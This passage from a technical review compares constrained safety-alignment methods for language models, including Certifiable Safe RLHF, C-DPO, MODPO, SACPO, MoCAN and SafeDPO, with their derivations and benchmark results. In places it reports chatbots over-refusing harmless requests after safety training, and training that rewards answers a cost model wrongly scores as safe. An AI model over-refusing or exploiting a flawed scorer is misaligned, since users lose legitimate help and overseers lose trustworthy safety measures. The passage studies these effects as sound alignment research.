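HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes familiar prompts, but RAD was tested on new ones from HarmBench, a public collection of hostile prompts not used in training, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The exponential version beat Safe RLHF in 28% of comparisons and lost in 20%, while the equal-weight version won 38% and lost 40%. Extra weight on the worst answers seems to help slightly with unfamiliar attacks, although results for some versions varied widely between runs. Part of the difference may come from the optimiser, since RAD used a simpler algorithm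 than Safe RLHF's PPO.

This test shows only which of two models was less harmful on HarmBench. Both could still have given many dangerous answers, so the test doesn't show that RAD's mathematical result guarantees safety there.

### What does "certifiable" mean?

The Certifiable Safe RLHF of Pandit and colleagues replaces the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty, and they support it with a theorem. If every reward lies between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ and $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, the best possible model under their objective exceeds the limit on average cost by at most $\varepsilon$. The idea is that the penalty for any larger violation would outweigh the reward the model could gain from it.

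The printed proof assumes that a model within the limit earns an average reward of at least zero, but reward models can give negative scores, and the theorem allows them. Without that assumption, the same argument needs a $\lambda$ twice as large.

Even the smaller value can be impractical. Pandit and colleagues' cost scores run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for an unsafe answer. If rewards ranged from −10 to 10, keeping the violation below 0.01 would require a $\lambda$ of at least 1,000. With their heavy penalty, a $\lambda$ of 30, the theorem would still allow the average cost to exceed the limit by 0.33.

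In practice, the researchers choose a moderate $\lambda$ by experiment, without using $R_{\max}$. Training also stops before it reaches the best possible model. The theorem gives a good reason to try a fixed penalty, but its guarantee doesn't cover the chatbot they trained.

This method, too, lets low scores offset a high one. If nine answers score 0.1 and one scores 0.9, the average is 0.18 and the penalty is zero. Pandit and colleagues limited the average because they expected a constraint on every answer to make training brittle. RePO may be a compromise, since it penalises each violation but averages the penalties across the batch.

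They also offer a stronger guarantee for the moment when the chatbot replies. It writes several candidate answers and sends the one with the highest value of

$$R(x,y) - \lambda \max\big(C(x,y) - d,\; 0\big)$$

where $d$ is the cost limit. If at least one candidate is within the limit and $\lambda$ is large enough, the chosen answer exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$. This bound applies to individual answers and doesn't depend on perfect training. With ten candidates, the researchers report more than 90% safe answers, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF.

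A developer could get an exact bound more simply by discarding every candidate response over the limit, much as BeaverTails proposed doing with its moderation classifier. Neither approach helps if all the candidates are unsafe, unless the chatbot can fall back on a standard refusal.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) present LARA in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. LARA works without changing the model's weights. It sets $\lambda$ on a small sample of prompts, then uses reward minus $\lambda$ times cost to choose among complete answers or to guide generation token by token. Its theory covers the average cost only when it chooses among complete answers, and Chittepu and colleagues warn that $\lambda$ may be wrong if users' prompts differ from the sample.

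### From a safe score to a safe answer

We can divide harmful answers into those that the cost model catches and those that it misses. If a positive cost means unsafe, then

$$\Pr(\text{harmful}) \;\le\; \Pr(C > 0) + \Pr(\text{harmful and } C \le 0)$$

RePO is designed to reduce the first term on the right. HC-RLHF, RAD and the fixed penalty affect it less directly, through the average or the distribution of the scores. None of these methods limits the second term, which depends on the cost model's errors.

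Pandit and colleagues' human evaluation gives an idea of how large that term can be. Their cost model scored 898 of their chatbot's answers to 1,000 prompts as safe, but human experts judged 56 of those unsafe. If the chatbot had withheld every answer that the cost model flagged, about 6% of the answers it sent would have been unsafe.

The cost model also flagged 14 of the chatbot's answers to 120 new jailbreak prompts, far fewer than the 98 it flagged for Safe RLHF. Even after training under the fixed penalty, then, some individual answers still get unsafe scores. The count of 14 excludes any harmful answers that the cost model missed.

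Training could make such misses more common, since it rewards answers that the cost model mistakes for safe. Pandit and colleagues' data show no sign of this. Experts rejected about 9% of the Safe RLHF answers that the new cost model had accepted, and a smaller share of the accepted answers from the chatbot trained with that cost model. But the prompts came from the researchers' own test set, so this is weak evidence about new kinds of attack.

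A developer who wants a bound on harm itself could keep HC-RLHF's final test but replace the cost scores with human judgements. If annotators checked answers to 1,000 randomly chosen prompts and found none unsafe, the developer could be 95% confident that the true rate of unsafe answers was below about 0.3%. The bound would depend on the annotators' definition of harm and would apply only to prompts like those in the sample, so a new kind of jailbreak would require another test.

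## Can the constraint be kept when DPO replaces reinforcement learning?

In principle it can, because DPO and reinforcement learning have the same optimal model for any fixed weight on cost. DPO can therefore enforce a limit on average cost if a developer knows the right weight and has preference pairs that reflect it. Four groups found different ways to supply the weight, the pairs, or both. Their tests on 7-billion-parameter models suggest that these methods work at least as well as reinforcement learning and take less computation, but few of the tests checked whether the trained model met a limit.

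Safe RLHF uses six networks: the chatbot, its frozen reference model, the reward model, the cost model, and a critic for each of the two scores. The chatbot also writes new answers throughout training, and the objective shifts as the multiplier changes. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) says this approach takes a lot of computation and is often unstable. A DPO training step needs only the chatbot and the reference model, and it uses a fixed set of answers. But ordinary DPO learns from one ordering of each pair, so it can't include a separate harm score.

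### The best model for a fixed multiplier

Suppose that the multiplier $\lambda$ is fixed and that the average cost may not exceed a limit $C$. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \lambda\,(c(x,y) - C)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The term $\lambda C$ is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect which one is best. What remains is the ordinary RLHF objective with the combined score $r_\lambda = r - \lambda c$ in place of the reward, so the earlier formula for the best model still applies:

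$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_\lambda(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z_\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. (Safe RLHF also divides the combined score by $1+\lambda$, so its multipliers aren't directly comparable with the ones here.)

An invented example has three possible answers to one risky question, with $\beta$ and $\lambda$ both set to 1.

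| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Cost | Reward minus cost | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.50 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Safe advice | 0.30 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.59 |
| Harmful instructions | 0.20 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.05 |

The last column is each reference probability multiplied by $e$ raised to the combined score (about 1.36, 2.22 and 0.20), then divided by the sum of these products. Safe advice overtakes the refusal because it is equally safe and more useful.

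Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi_\lambda$ and comparing two answers to the same prompt makes $Z_\lambda(x)$ cancel, as it does in ordinary DPO:

$$\beta\, h_\lambda(y_1) - \beta\, h_\lambda(y_2) = r_\lambda(x,y_1) - r_\lambda(x,y_2)$$

Here $h_\lambda(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio of answer $y$'s probability under $\pi_\lambda$ to its probability under the reference model. If annotators chose between answers according to $r_\lambda$, training on their choices with the standard DPO loss would therefore lead to $\pi_\lambda$.

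Nobody has collected choices based on the combined score. BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF record separately which answer is more helpful and which is less harmful. If one answer is better on both, it has the higher combined score for any value of $\lambda$. If the rankings conflict, which one scores higher depends on how much the two answers differ in helpfulness and in harmfulness, and the rankings don't record the size of either difference.

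### Relabelling pairs with a combined score

Liu and colleagues at Tulane University developed Constrained DPO (C-DPO), which gets the missing amounts from reward and cost models. They used the Peking group's published models to score both answers in each of 15,000 BeaverTails pairs. For a given $\lambda$, they marked the answer with the higher $r - \lambda c$ as preferred and trained with DPO on the relabelled pairs.

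To adjust $\lambda$, they then had the trained model write four answers to each of 1,000 training prompts and scored the answers with the cost model. If the average cost was above the limit, $\lambda$ rose by 0.04 times the excess, and if it was below, $\lambda$ fell by 0.04 times the shortfall. The researchers started $\lambda$ at 0.5 and set the algorithm to run for 15 rounds, each with its own DPO training. The algorithm picks the model with the highest average reward among those that meet the limit.

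With a limit of zero, $\lambda$ settled near 0.4. The researchers started from Llama-2-7B, which they had fine-tuned on BeaverTails. They compared several models on 2,000 BeaverTails test prompts, with five answers to each prompt.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO for helpfulness only | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Beaver-v1 (Safe RLHF) | 0.39 | −11.64 |
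| C-DPO, $\lambda = 1$ | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| C-DPO, $\lambda = 0.4$ | 4.26 | −0.58 |

C-DPO at 0.4 met the limit on average and kept about two thirds of the reward that DPO reached without one. But its costs varied so widely that, if they were normally distributed, nearly half of the answers would have scored as unsafe. The researchers note that this model gave more harmful answers than the one trained at $\lambda = 1$.

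The comparison with Safe RLHF is less informative. Beaver-v1 started from Alpaca-7B, which is based on the older LLaMA, so some of C-DPO's lead in reward may come from a better starting model. Beaver-v1's cost was also far below the limit, so the C-DPO model with $\lambda = 1$ is a closer match. That model scored 2.5 points higher than Beaver-v1 on reward and 2.2 points higher on cost. The same reward and cost models labelled C-DPO's training pairs and scored the results, so the test shows how well the method optimises those scores but is weak evidence about real harm.

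The labelling also departs from the proof, which assumes that an answer with a slightly higher combined score wins only slightly more than half the time. To save computation, Liu and colleagues always preferred the higher-scoring answer, so a lead of 0.1 points produced the same label as a lead of 10. With these labels, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' probabilities grows and never reaches a minimum. How far the model moves therefore depends on when training stops, as well as on $\lambda$ and $\beta$.

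C-DPO ran on one 40GB GPU, whereas the Safe RLHF developers tested their code on eight 80GB ones. Part of the difference comes from LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network and would also reduce the memory needed for PPO. C-DPO lacks one of DPO's attractions, as the C-DPO researchers acknowledge, because it requires first training a reward model and a cost model. But these models don't have to share memory with the chatbot during the DPO steps. They score the fixed answers once, and then only the new answers that the chatbot writes between rounds.

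### Keeping the human labels and adding a margin

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, had already found a way to train on human helpfulness labels without replacing them. Their method, multi-objective DPO (MODPO), begins by training one model with DPO on the harmlessness rankings alone. How much likelier that model makes an answer than the reference model does serves as a harmlessness score, and its negative serves as a cost $c$. The chatbot then trains on the helpfulness pairs with the loss

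$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\tfrac{\beta}{w}\big(h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\big) + \tfrac{1-w}{w}\big(c(x,y_w) - c(x,y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

where $y_w$ is the more helpful answer, $w$ is the weight on helpfulness and $1-w$ the weight on harmlessness. The second term is a margin that corrects for the difference in harm. A given $w$ corresponds to a multiplier of $\lambda = (1-w)/w$, so equal weights give $\lambda = 1$.

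In the three-answer example, the harmful instructions earn one more point of reward than the safe advice, so annotators who judge only helpfulness would choose them about 73% of the time. The harmful instructions also have a cost 3 points higher, so with $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta/w = 1$ the margin is 3. The loss is lowest when the number inside $\sigma$ is 1, which requires the difference in $h_\theta$ to be −2. Training therefore divides the probability of the harmful instructions relative to the advice by about 7.4, even though most annotators preferred them. The table shows the same shift, with the ratio falling from 0.20 : 0.30 to about 0.05 : 0.59.

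MODPO trains a separate model for each of several weights, without setting a limit on harm. A developer can then measure the resulting models and choose one. Zhou and colleagues tested six weights on Alpaca-7B with a 10,000-entry subset of BeaverTails, using 80% of it for training. In one experiment, they replaced the human labels with choices made by the Peking group's reward and cost models, so they could measure success with the same models.

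MODPO traded off helpfulness and harmlessness at least as well as PPO with fixed weights. PPO did slightly better on harmlessness, which the researchers suggest is because refusing is an easy strategy for reinforcement learning to discover. With a stronger drift penalty ($\beta = 0.5$ instead of 0.1), MODPO's lead was larger, but its models also moved somewhat further from the reference model, so the comparison is not entirely equal.

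MODPO also beat two simpler ways of using DPO with separate labels. One added a DPO loss on the helpfulness labels to a DPO loss on the harmlessness labels, and the other averaged the weights of a helpful model and a harmless model. When the labels for a pair conflict, the two losses in the first method push the model in opposite directions, and neither accounts for how much the responses differ in harm.

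In the experiment with the original human labels, the researchers used GPT-4 to judge harmlessness and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to judge helpfulness. MODPO again had better trade-offs than PPO. The researchers used no human judges. They also did not compare MODPO with Safe RLHF, so the experiment tests whether DPO can replace reinforcement learning at a fixed weight.

It also measures the computation saved. Training one model took 4.0 GPU-hours with MODPO and 13.8 with PPO, both with LoRA on the same type of GPU. For all six weights, that comes to about 24 GPU-hours instead of 83. Developers can train the harmlessness model once and reuse it for every weight.

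### Training for one criterion at a time

Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, avoid the combined score by splitting the exponential into two factors:

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \underbrace{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}_{\text{best model for helpfulness}} \;\times\; e^{-\lambda\, c(x,y)/\beta}$$

The first factor is proportional to the best model for helpfulness alone. A developer can train that model with DPO on helpfulness labels, freeze a copy as the new reference model, and train again on harmlessness labels with $\beta/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. If both stages reach their best possible models, the result is $\pi_\lambda$. The researchers, from the Japanese internet company LY Corporation, the University of Tsukuba and the research institute RIKEN, call this method SACPO.

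The order of the stages makes no difference in theory, since multiplication gives the same result either way. The three-answer example shows both routes.

| Stage | Refusal | Safe advice | Harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After helpfulness only | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Then harmlessness | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| After harmlessness only | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
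| Then helpfulness | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Both training orders produce the same final probabilities as the combined score, although the model is quite different midway through. After helpfulness training alone, it gives harmful instructions more than half the time.

SACPO puts fewer demands on the data than C-DPO or MODPO. The two sets of labels can cover different prompts, and each stage can use a different training method. Wachi and colleagues also tried Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from individual answers marked good or bad rather than from pairs. A developer can also start from a public model already trained to be helpful and add only the harmlessness stage.

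The researchers tested SACPO on Alpaca-7B with more than 30,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4 compared each trained model with Alpaca-7B, judging helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts and harmlessness on 83 hostile ones. A judge can easily mistake a careful refusal of a hostile prompt for a useful answer, and in early trials GPT-4 rated safe models as more helpful than the researchers did. They therefore used separate prompts for the two measures.

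Models trained with DPO for helpfulness and then for harmlessness did better than Safe RLHF's models on both. Helpfulness dropped slightly in the second stage, while harmlessness improved substantially. Training with KTO for helpfulness and then DPO for harmlessness also worked well, but results were much worse when KTO was used for harmlessness. The researchers suspect that KTO is unsuited to harmlessness training and leave the question of why to later work.

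The baselines included all three Beaver models. SACPO had the same conditions as Beaver-v1 and less favourable data than the later two, which makes its lead more impressive. But with only 83 test prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and one near 80% about 9.

These win rates also don't show whether SACPO kept average cost below a limit. Harmlessness rankings don't determine where zero falls on the cost scale, so a developer who trains on them alone can't check whether the limit was met. Although their theory starts from a constraint, Wachi and colleagues searched over fixed weights, trying many values of $\beta/\lambda$ and looking at the resulting balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

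One proposed way to reduce the compute needed for the search is to train only two models. The first is trained for helpfulness, and the second for helpfulness and then for harmlessness with a deliberately high $\lambda$. Averaging their weights in different proportions produces intermediate models without further training. This worked better than averaging a helpfulness-only model with a harmlessness-only one.

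There is a mathematical reason to expect something like this to work. Averaging the log-probabilities that the two ideal models give to complete answers, with a share $q$ for the safer model, would produce exactly the best model for a multiplier of $q\lambda$. Averaging network weights is a different operation, so a share of one half may not correspond to half the multiplier. A developer would still have to measure the merged model's cost to know whether it met a limit.

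### Why the order can matter in practice

Wachi and colleagues found that reversing the order of the stages usually gave models of comparable quality, but sometimes there was a noticeable gap. The gap was especially large when they trained for harmlessness first and used a $\beta/\lambda$ of 0.01. They suggest that the model may be unable to represent the ideal solution, or that DPO may not find it.

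The three-answer example shows how incomplete training could cause such a gap. Suppose the second stage applies only half of the intended change in log-odds. If harmlessness comes second, the model gives harmful instructions about 20% of the time. If helpfulness comes second, it gives them only about 3% of the time, but refuses in 49% of cases instead of 36%. In both cases, the criterion trained second gets too little weight. The second stage can also damage what the model learned in the first, which the ideal formula rules out.

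The equivalence also assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the pairs cover the answers the chatbot might give. Most of the answers in these datasets came from Alpaca-7B, and DPO doesn't sample new ones. A model that has moved away from Alpaca may give answers unlike any in the training pairs, with no labels to correct them. Safe RLHF scores the chatbot's current answers, although its cost model may also be unreliable on unfamiliar ones.

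SACPO's theory allows for errors in the learned scores, but its guarantee weakens quickly as those errors grow. The bound on how far average safety can fall short of the requirement contains a factor of $e^{2\Gamma/\beta}$, where $\Gamma$ combines the uncertainty in the two scores with the error in $\lambda$. If $\Gamma$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.1, this factor is about 55. The actual shortfall could be much smaller than the bound, but a developer couldn't rely on the theorem alone to certify that a model meets the requirement.

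### Finding the multiplier before training

C-DPO trains a whole model to find out whether one value of $\lambda$ is too high or too low. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, show that the reference model's answers are enough to work this out. For each $\lambda$, they calculate the highest value that the training objective could reach:

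$$D(\lambda) = \beta\;\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\log\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\,(c(x,y) - C)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

This is called the dual function. The inner average is over answers written by the reference model, so estimating it requires sampling and scoring but no training. The slope of $D$ at any $\lambda$ is the limit $C$ minus the average cost of $\pi_\lambda$, so $\pi_\lambda$ meets the limit exactly where the slope is zero. Because $D$ is convex, or bowl-shaped, a simple downhill search over $\lambda$ finds the right multiplier. If the most helpful model already meets the limit, the search stops at $\lambda = 0$.

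In the three-answer example with a limit of zero, the best model at $\lambda = 0$ has an average cost of 0.59, which is above the limit. At $\lambda = 1$ the average is −0.84, lower than it needs to be. The right value is about 0.27, where the average cost is exactly zero. Even with the exact multiplier, the model would still give harmful instructions a third of the time, because a limit on the average lets two safe answers with a cost of −1 offset one harmful answer with a cost of 2.

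Huang and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania, turned the idea into a method called MoCAN. They sampled 128 answers from Alpaca-7B to each of 1,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and scored them with the Peking group's reward and cost models. After finding $\lambda$, they relabelled answer pairs with the combined score and trained once with DPO. Unlike Liu and colleagues, they drew each label at random with the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives, as the theory requires, so when two scores were close, the lower-scoring answer was often labelled as preferred.

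The eight targets for how much safer the model should be than Alpaca-7B ranged from allowing a slight decline of 1.4 points on the cost scale to requiring an improvement of 5.4. The improvements measured after training were close to those calculated beforehand, and the models nearly met their targets. This is the most direct evidence from the four methods that DPO can keep a constraint chosen in advance. But the same cost model set the targets and measured the results, so any harm it missed would not have appeared in either the calculated or the measured improvements.

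GPT-4-turbo also compared the models with Alpaca-7B. At any given level of helpfulness, MoCAN's models were safer than Beaver-v1 and models trained with DPO for only helpfulness or only safety. The experiment didn't include C-DPO or SACPO, so it doesn't show that an exact multiplier gives better models than a rough search.

Huang and colleagues criticise C-DPO on theoretical grounds because its update rule does not stop $\lambda$ from falling below zero, at which point training would reward harm. This could happen if the most helpful model were already well within the limit. In the C-DPO experiment, the most helpful model was far over the limit, and $\lambda$ stayed positive.

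How much computation MoCAN saves depends on how many rounds the alternative needs. With its published settings, C-DPO runs 15 rounds of DPO training and samples 60,000 answers to adjust $\lambda$. MoCAN samples 128,000 answers but trains only once. To try another limit or $\beta$, a developer can reuse the same scored answers and needs only one more training run.

Estimating $\lambda$ accurately requires many sampled answers per prompt. About 600 prompts were enough for the estimate to settle, but with fewer than 100 answers per prompt it came out too high when the safety target was strict. This happens because the estimate weights answers exponentially by their combined score. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer that scores one point higher than another counts about 22,000 times as much, so the estimate depends on a few of the best answers, which a small sample may not contain. If $\lambda$ is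 too high, the model is trained to be safer than the target requires and less helpful than it could be.

PECAN is a version of the method for developers who have no reward or cost model. It trains one model for helpfulness and another for safety with DPO, uses their probabilities as scores to find $\lambda$, and then trains the final chatbot. This takes three training runs instead of one. PECAN did slightly worse than MoCAN, mainly because those probabilities measured helpfulness and safety inaccurately.

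PECAN can't use an absolute limit such as "average cost below zero", because it too learns only from rankings. It can only require an improvement over the reference model, so Huang and colleagues state all their limits that way. They didn't measure whether PECAN's models achieved the required improvement, because the method has no safety model to measure it with.

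## Is it enough to rank safe answers above unsafe ones?

Ranking safe answers above unsafe ones is nearly enough to make a small chatbot answer the Peking group's test questions safely, but it doesn't account for how dangerous each unsafe answer is. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses DPO with only helpfulness rankings and yes-or-no safety labels, without a reward model, cost model or multiplier. Human annotators found the resulting chatbot about as safe and as helpful as one trained with Safe RLHF, which took 25 times as long to train.

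### Four kinds of pair

Kim and colleagues, at the Korean company LG's AI research group, start from pairs ranked by helpfulness and use the safety labels to edit them:

- **Both answers safe:** they keep the pair, and the more helpful answer stays preferred.
- **Only the more helpful answer safe:** they keep the pair as it is.
- **Only the less helpful answer safe:** they swap the two, so that the safe answer becomes the preferred one.
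- **Both answers unsafe:** they discard the pair.

For the grocery store question from BeaverTails, SafeDPO would swap the preference order in the two pairs that contain the theft plan, so that each refusal is preferred to it. Between the two refusals, it would still prefer the more helpful one.

The chatbot then trains on the edited pairs with the loss

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(y_w) - \beta\, h_\theta(y_l) - m\Delta\big)\Big]$$

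where $m$ is 1 if the pair has one safe and one unsafe answer and 0 otherwise. The safety margin $\Delta$ is zero or more. At zero, this is ordinary DPO on the edited pairs.

A larger margin makes training push safe and unsafe answers apart harder and for longer. At the start of training, the push on a mixed pair is half its maximum strength without a margin and almost the full maximum with a margin of 10. The push falls to 1% of its maximum when $\beta h_\theta(y_w) - \beta h_\theta(y_l)$ reaches 4.6 without a margin, or 14.6 with a margin of 10.

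### Where the rule comes from

SafeDPO begins with the same strict condition as RePO, that no answer may have a cost above zero. Kim and colleagues enforce it by giving each unsafe answer a reward of minus infinity. The formula for the best model then becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} & \text{if } y \text{ is safe} \\ 0 & \text{if } y \text{ is unsafe} \end{cases}$$

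In the three-answer example from the previous section, the refusal gets a weight of 0.50 and the safe advice gets 0.30 × 2.72, or about 0.82. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.38 for the refusal and 0.62 for the advice. The harmful instructions get 0.

The editing rule follows from these rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer with an ordinary reward is always preferred to one with a reward of minus infinity, so the safe answer must win whenever it is paired with an unsafe one. If both answers are safe, the more helpful one still wins. If both are unsafe, the difference in their rewards has no meaning, and the ideal model would write neither, so Kim and colleagues leave these pairs out.

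The proof assumes that every safety label is correct, that the helpfulness choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that rewards are bounded, and that the reference model gives safe answers at least some minimum probability on every prompt. The last condition is easy to accept because a refusal is nearly always possible. As with ordinary DPO, the pairs would also have to cover the answers the chatbot might write.

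Discarding pairs makes this coverage harder to achieve. With the first round of Safe RLHF data, SafeDPO would discard 44% of the pairs and learn what to avoid from the 15% that are mixed. If both answers to a question were unsafe, the chatbot would have to learn how to answer it from mixed pairs on other questions.

As in C-DPO, the loss on a mixed pair has no minimum at any finite gap, so a real model can only approach a probability of zero for unsafe answers. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin $\Delta$ doesn't change the ideal model, which gives unsafe answers no probability. But training stops well short of that ideal, and the margin affects how close the model gets.

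### Results on PKU-SafeRLHF

Kim and colleagues used PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a version of the dataset with about 27,000 training pairs. They fine-tuned a Llama 2-based copy of Alpaca-7B on this data, then used the resulting model as the starting point for SafeDPO, Safe RLHF and several kinds of DPO. For SACPO, which trains for helpfulness and then for harmlessness, they tested the model that Wachi and colleagues published.

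The table covers one answer to each of 798 test prompts. The helpfulness scores come from the Peking group's unified reward model, rescaled so that the starting model scores 0 and the model trained with DPO for helpfulness scores 10. GPT-4 and the group's unified cost model judged safety.

| Training | Helpfulness | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.0 | 45.5% | 53.0% |
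| DPO for helpfulness | 10.0 | 37.6% | 43.4% |
| DPO for harmlessness | 0.5 | 75.7% | 83.8% |
| DPO on pairs whose preferred answer is safe | 9.1 | 49.8% | 58.7% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.2 | 89.0% | 96.6% |
| SACPO | 2.8 | 89.6% | 96.1% |
| SafeDPO, margin of 10 | 4.6 | 96.9% | 100.0% |

The cost model flagged 25 of SafeDPO's answers and 88 of Safe RLHF's. When Kim and colleagues repeated both methods with three random seeds, SafeDPO's average cost was again much lower, at −6.2 compared with −2.7 for Safe RLHF.

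Five annotators found almost no difference between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF when they judged two answers from each model to 100 of the test questions. They rated 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers safe and 49.9% helpful, compared with 93.2% and 49.7% for Safe RLHF. With only 200 answers from each model, a gap of about one percentage point could easily be chance. The human ratings support SafeDPO as a substitute for Safe RLHF that needs fewer resources, but they don't show that it is safer.

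The helpfulness results depend heavily on the judge. GPT-4 gave SafeDPO the highest helpfulness score, 8.1 out of 10, and gave DPO trained for helpfulness 4.3. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4 marks dangerous answers down even when asked about helpfulness. For example, a detailed list of scams scored 1 or 2, while a reply suggesting honest ways to earn money scored 8 to 10. The human annotators, who were told to disregard safety when judging helpfulness, rated the starting model the most helpful of the three they saw, at 86.8%.

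To reduce this effect, the researchers had the newer GPT-5.1 compare helpfulness only where both models' answers were safe. It rated SafeDPO's answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 60% of these cases and more helpful than SACPO's in 74%.

Changing the scoring models can reverse the result. The Peking group's first-round reward model, which closely resembles the one used to train Safe RLHF here, gave Safe RLHF 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO 1.3. Kim and colleagues conclude that Safe RLHF had overfitted to its own scoring models. That is probably right, but the unified models in the table aren't fully independent either, since Dai and colleagues trained them partly on the same first-round data.

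### How much do swapping and the margin matter?

The clearest evidence for swapping comes from comparing SafeDPO with DPO trained only on pairs whose preferred answer is safe. Both methods train on the same pairs, except that this version of DPO discards the ones SafeDPO would swap. With the margin set to 10 for both, DPO produced 62% safe answers and SafeDPO produced 97%. Removing bad examples is therefore not enough, and the chatbot also has to learn from pairs in which a useful but harmful answer loses. Swapping lowered helpfulness from 8.8 to 4.9, although some of the loss was presumably help with harmful requests.

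SafeDPO was about as safe as Safe RLHF even without a margin, and it stayed safe at margins up to 20. A margin of 50 reduced helpfulness. Kim and colleagues also added the margin to other kinds of DPO and called the gains modest. But when DPO was trained on harmlessness rankings, a margin of 10 raised its share of safe answers from 77% to 94%, so part of SafeDPO's lead over that method in the table comes from the margin.

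After SafeDPO training, five models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters gave between 95.5% and 97.9% safe answers. Training the 7B model took 23 minutes, while Safe RLHF took nearly ten hours, including the time to fit its reward and cost models. Kim and colleagues also ran the published code for MoCAN and PECAN, which set a multiplier before training. MoCAN produced at most 50% safe answers at the four multipliers they tried. PECAN reached 91%, but its helpfulness score was only 0.6.

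In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) applied SafeDPO to eight families of models and found that the models refused harmless requests more often and gave lower-quality answers.

### Keeping the pairs with two unsafe answers

Two years earlier, Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, had combined the same two labels without discarding any pairs. Their method, BFPO, ranks helpful safe answers first, then unhelpful safe ones, unhelpful unsafe ones and helpful unsafe ones, so a detailed criminal plan ranks below a vague one.

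If $y_1$ is the more helpful answer and $y_2$ the less helpful one, BFPO minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(h_\theta(y_1) - h_\theta(y_2) - g/\tau\big)^2\Big]$$

The target $g$ depends on the two safety labels, and a smaller $\tau$ makes every target gap wider. A positive target favours the more helpful answer and a negative one favours the less helpful. These are the targets in the main experiment, next to SafeDPO's treatment of the same pairs:

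| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | SafeDPO | BFPO target $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Keep | 0.5 |
| Safe | Unsafe | Keep, with margin | 1 |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swap, with margin | −1 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Discard | −0.5 |

Zhang and colleagues prove that a version of this loss has the same ideal model as RLHF with a reward that multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score. Unlike SafeDPO, BFPO targets a fixed gap, so even its ideal model gives unsafe answers some probability. In the three-answer example with $\tau$ at 1, the harmful instructions would keep about 9% of the probability if annotators always ranked them as most helpful and the refusal as least helpful. Zhang and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.01, making the gaps 100 times wider and the remaining probability negligible in theory.

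They trained Mistral-7B on 30,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 30,000 from UltraFeedback, a general helpfulness dataset whose answers they treated as safe. In tests of harmful generation, the trained model gave harmless answers to 95.2% of prompts, compared with 39.7% for a model trained with ordinary DPO on the same mixture.

Most of this gain seems to come from the squared loss. Identity preference optimization (IPO), which also aims for a fixed gap but uses only one ordering per pair, reached 89.8% with almost the same helpfulness as BFPO. The four-way labels and the batches drawn equally from the two datasets together account for at most the remaining five points or so.

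Zhang and colleagues also tried a version in which the target for two unsafe answers was zero. The share of harmless answers fell from 95.2% to 92.9%. This hints that comparisons between two unsafe answers contain useful information, but the change also shifted the other three targets, which may have contributed to the drop.

A second experiment further trained Zephyr-7B, an existing chatbot, with only 1,500 harmful prompts and no human labels. BFPO raised its share of harmless answers from 62.9% to 88.8%, while DPO raised it to 74.4%. The same classifier labelled the training answers and judged the results, so part of the improvement may be specific to that classifier's definition of harm.

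### Is SafeDPO's margin only a heuristic?

Kim and colleagues show that the margin does no damage to the ideal model, but they don't derive it from their objective. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, therefore call it a heuristic and offer a derivation. They subtract a finite penalty $C$ from the reward of each unsafe answer. With $s = 1$ for an unsafe answer and $s = 0$ for a safe one, the ideal model satisfies

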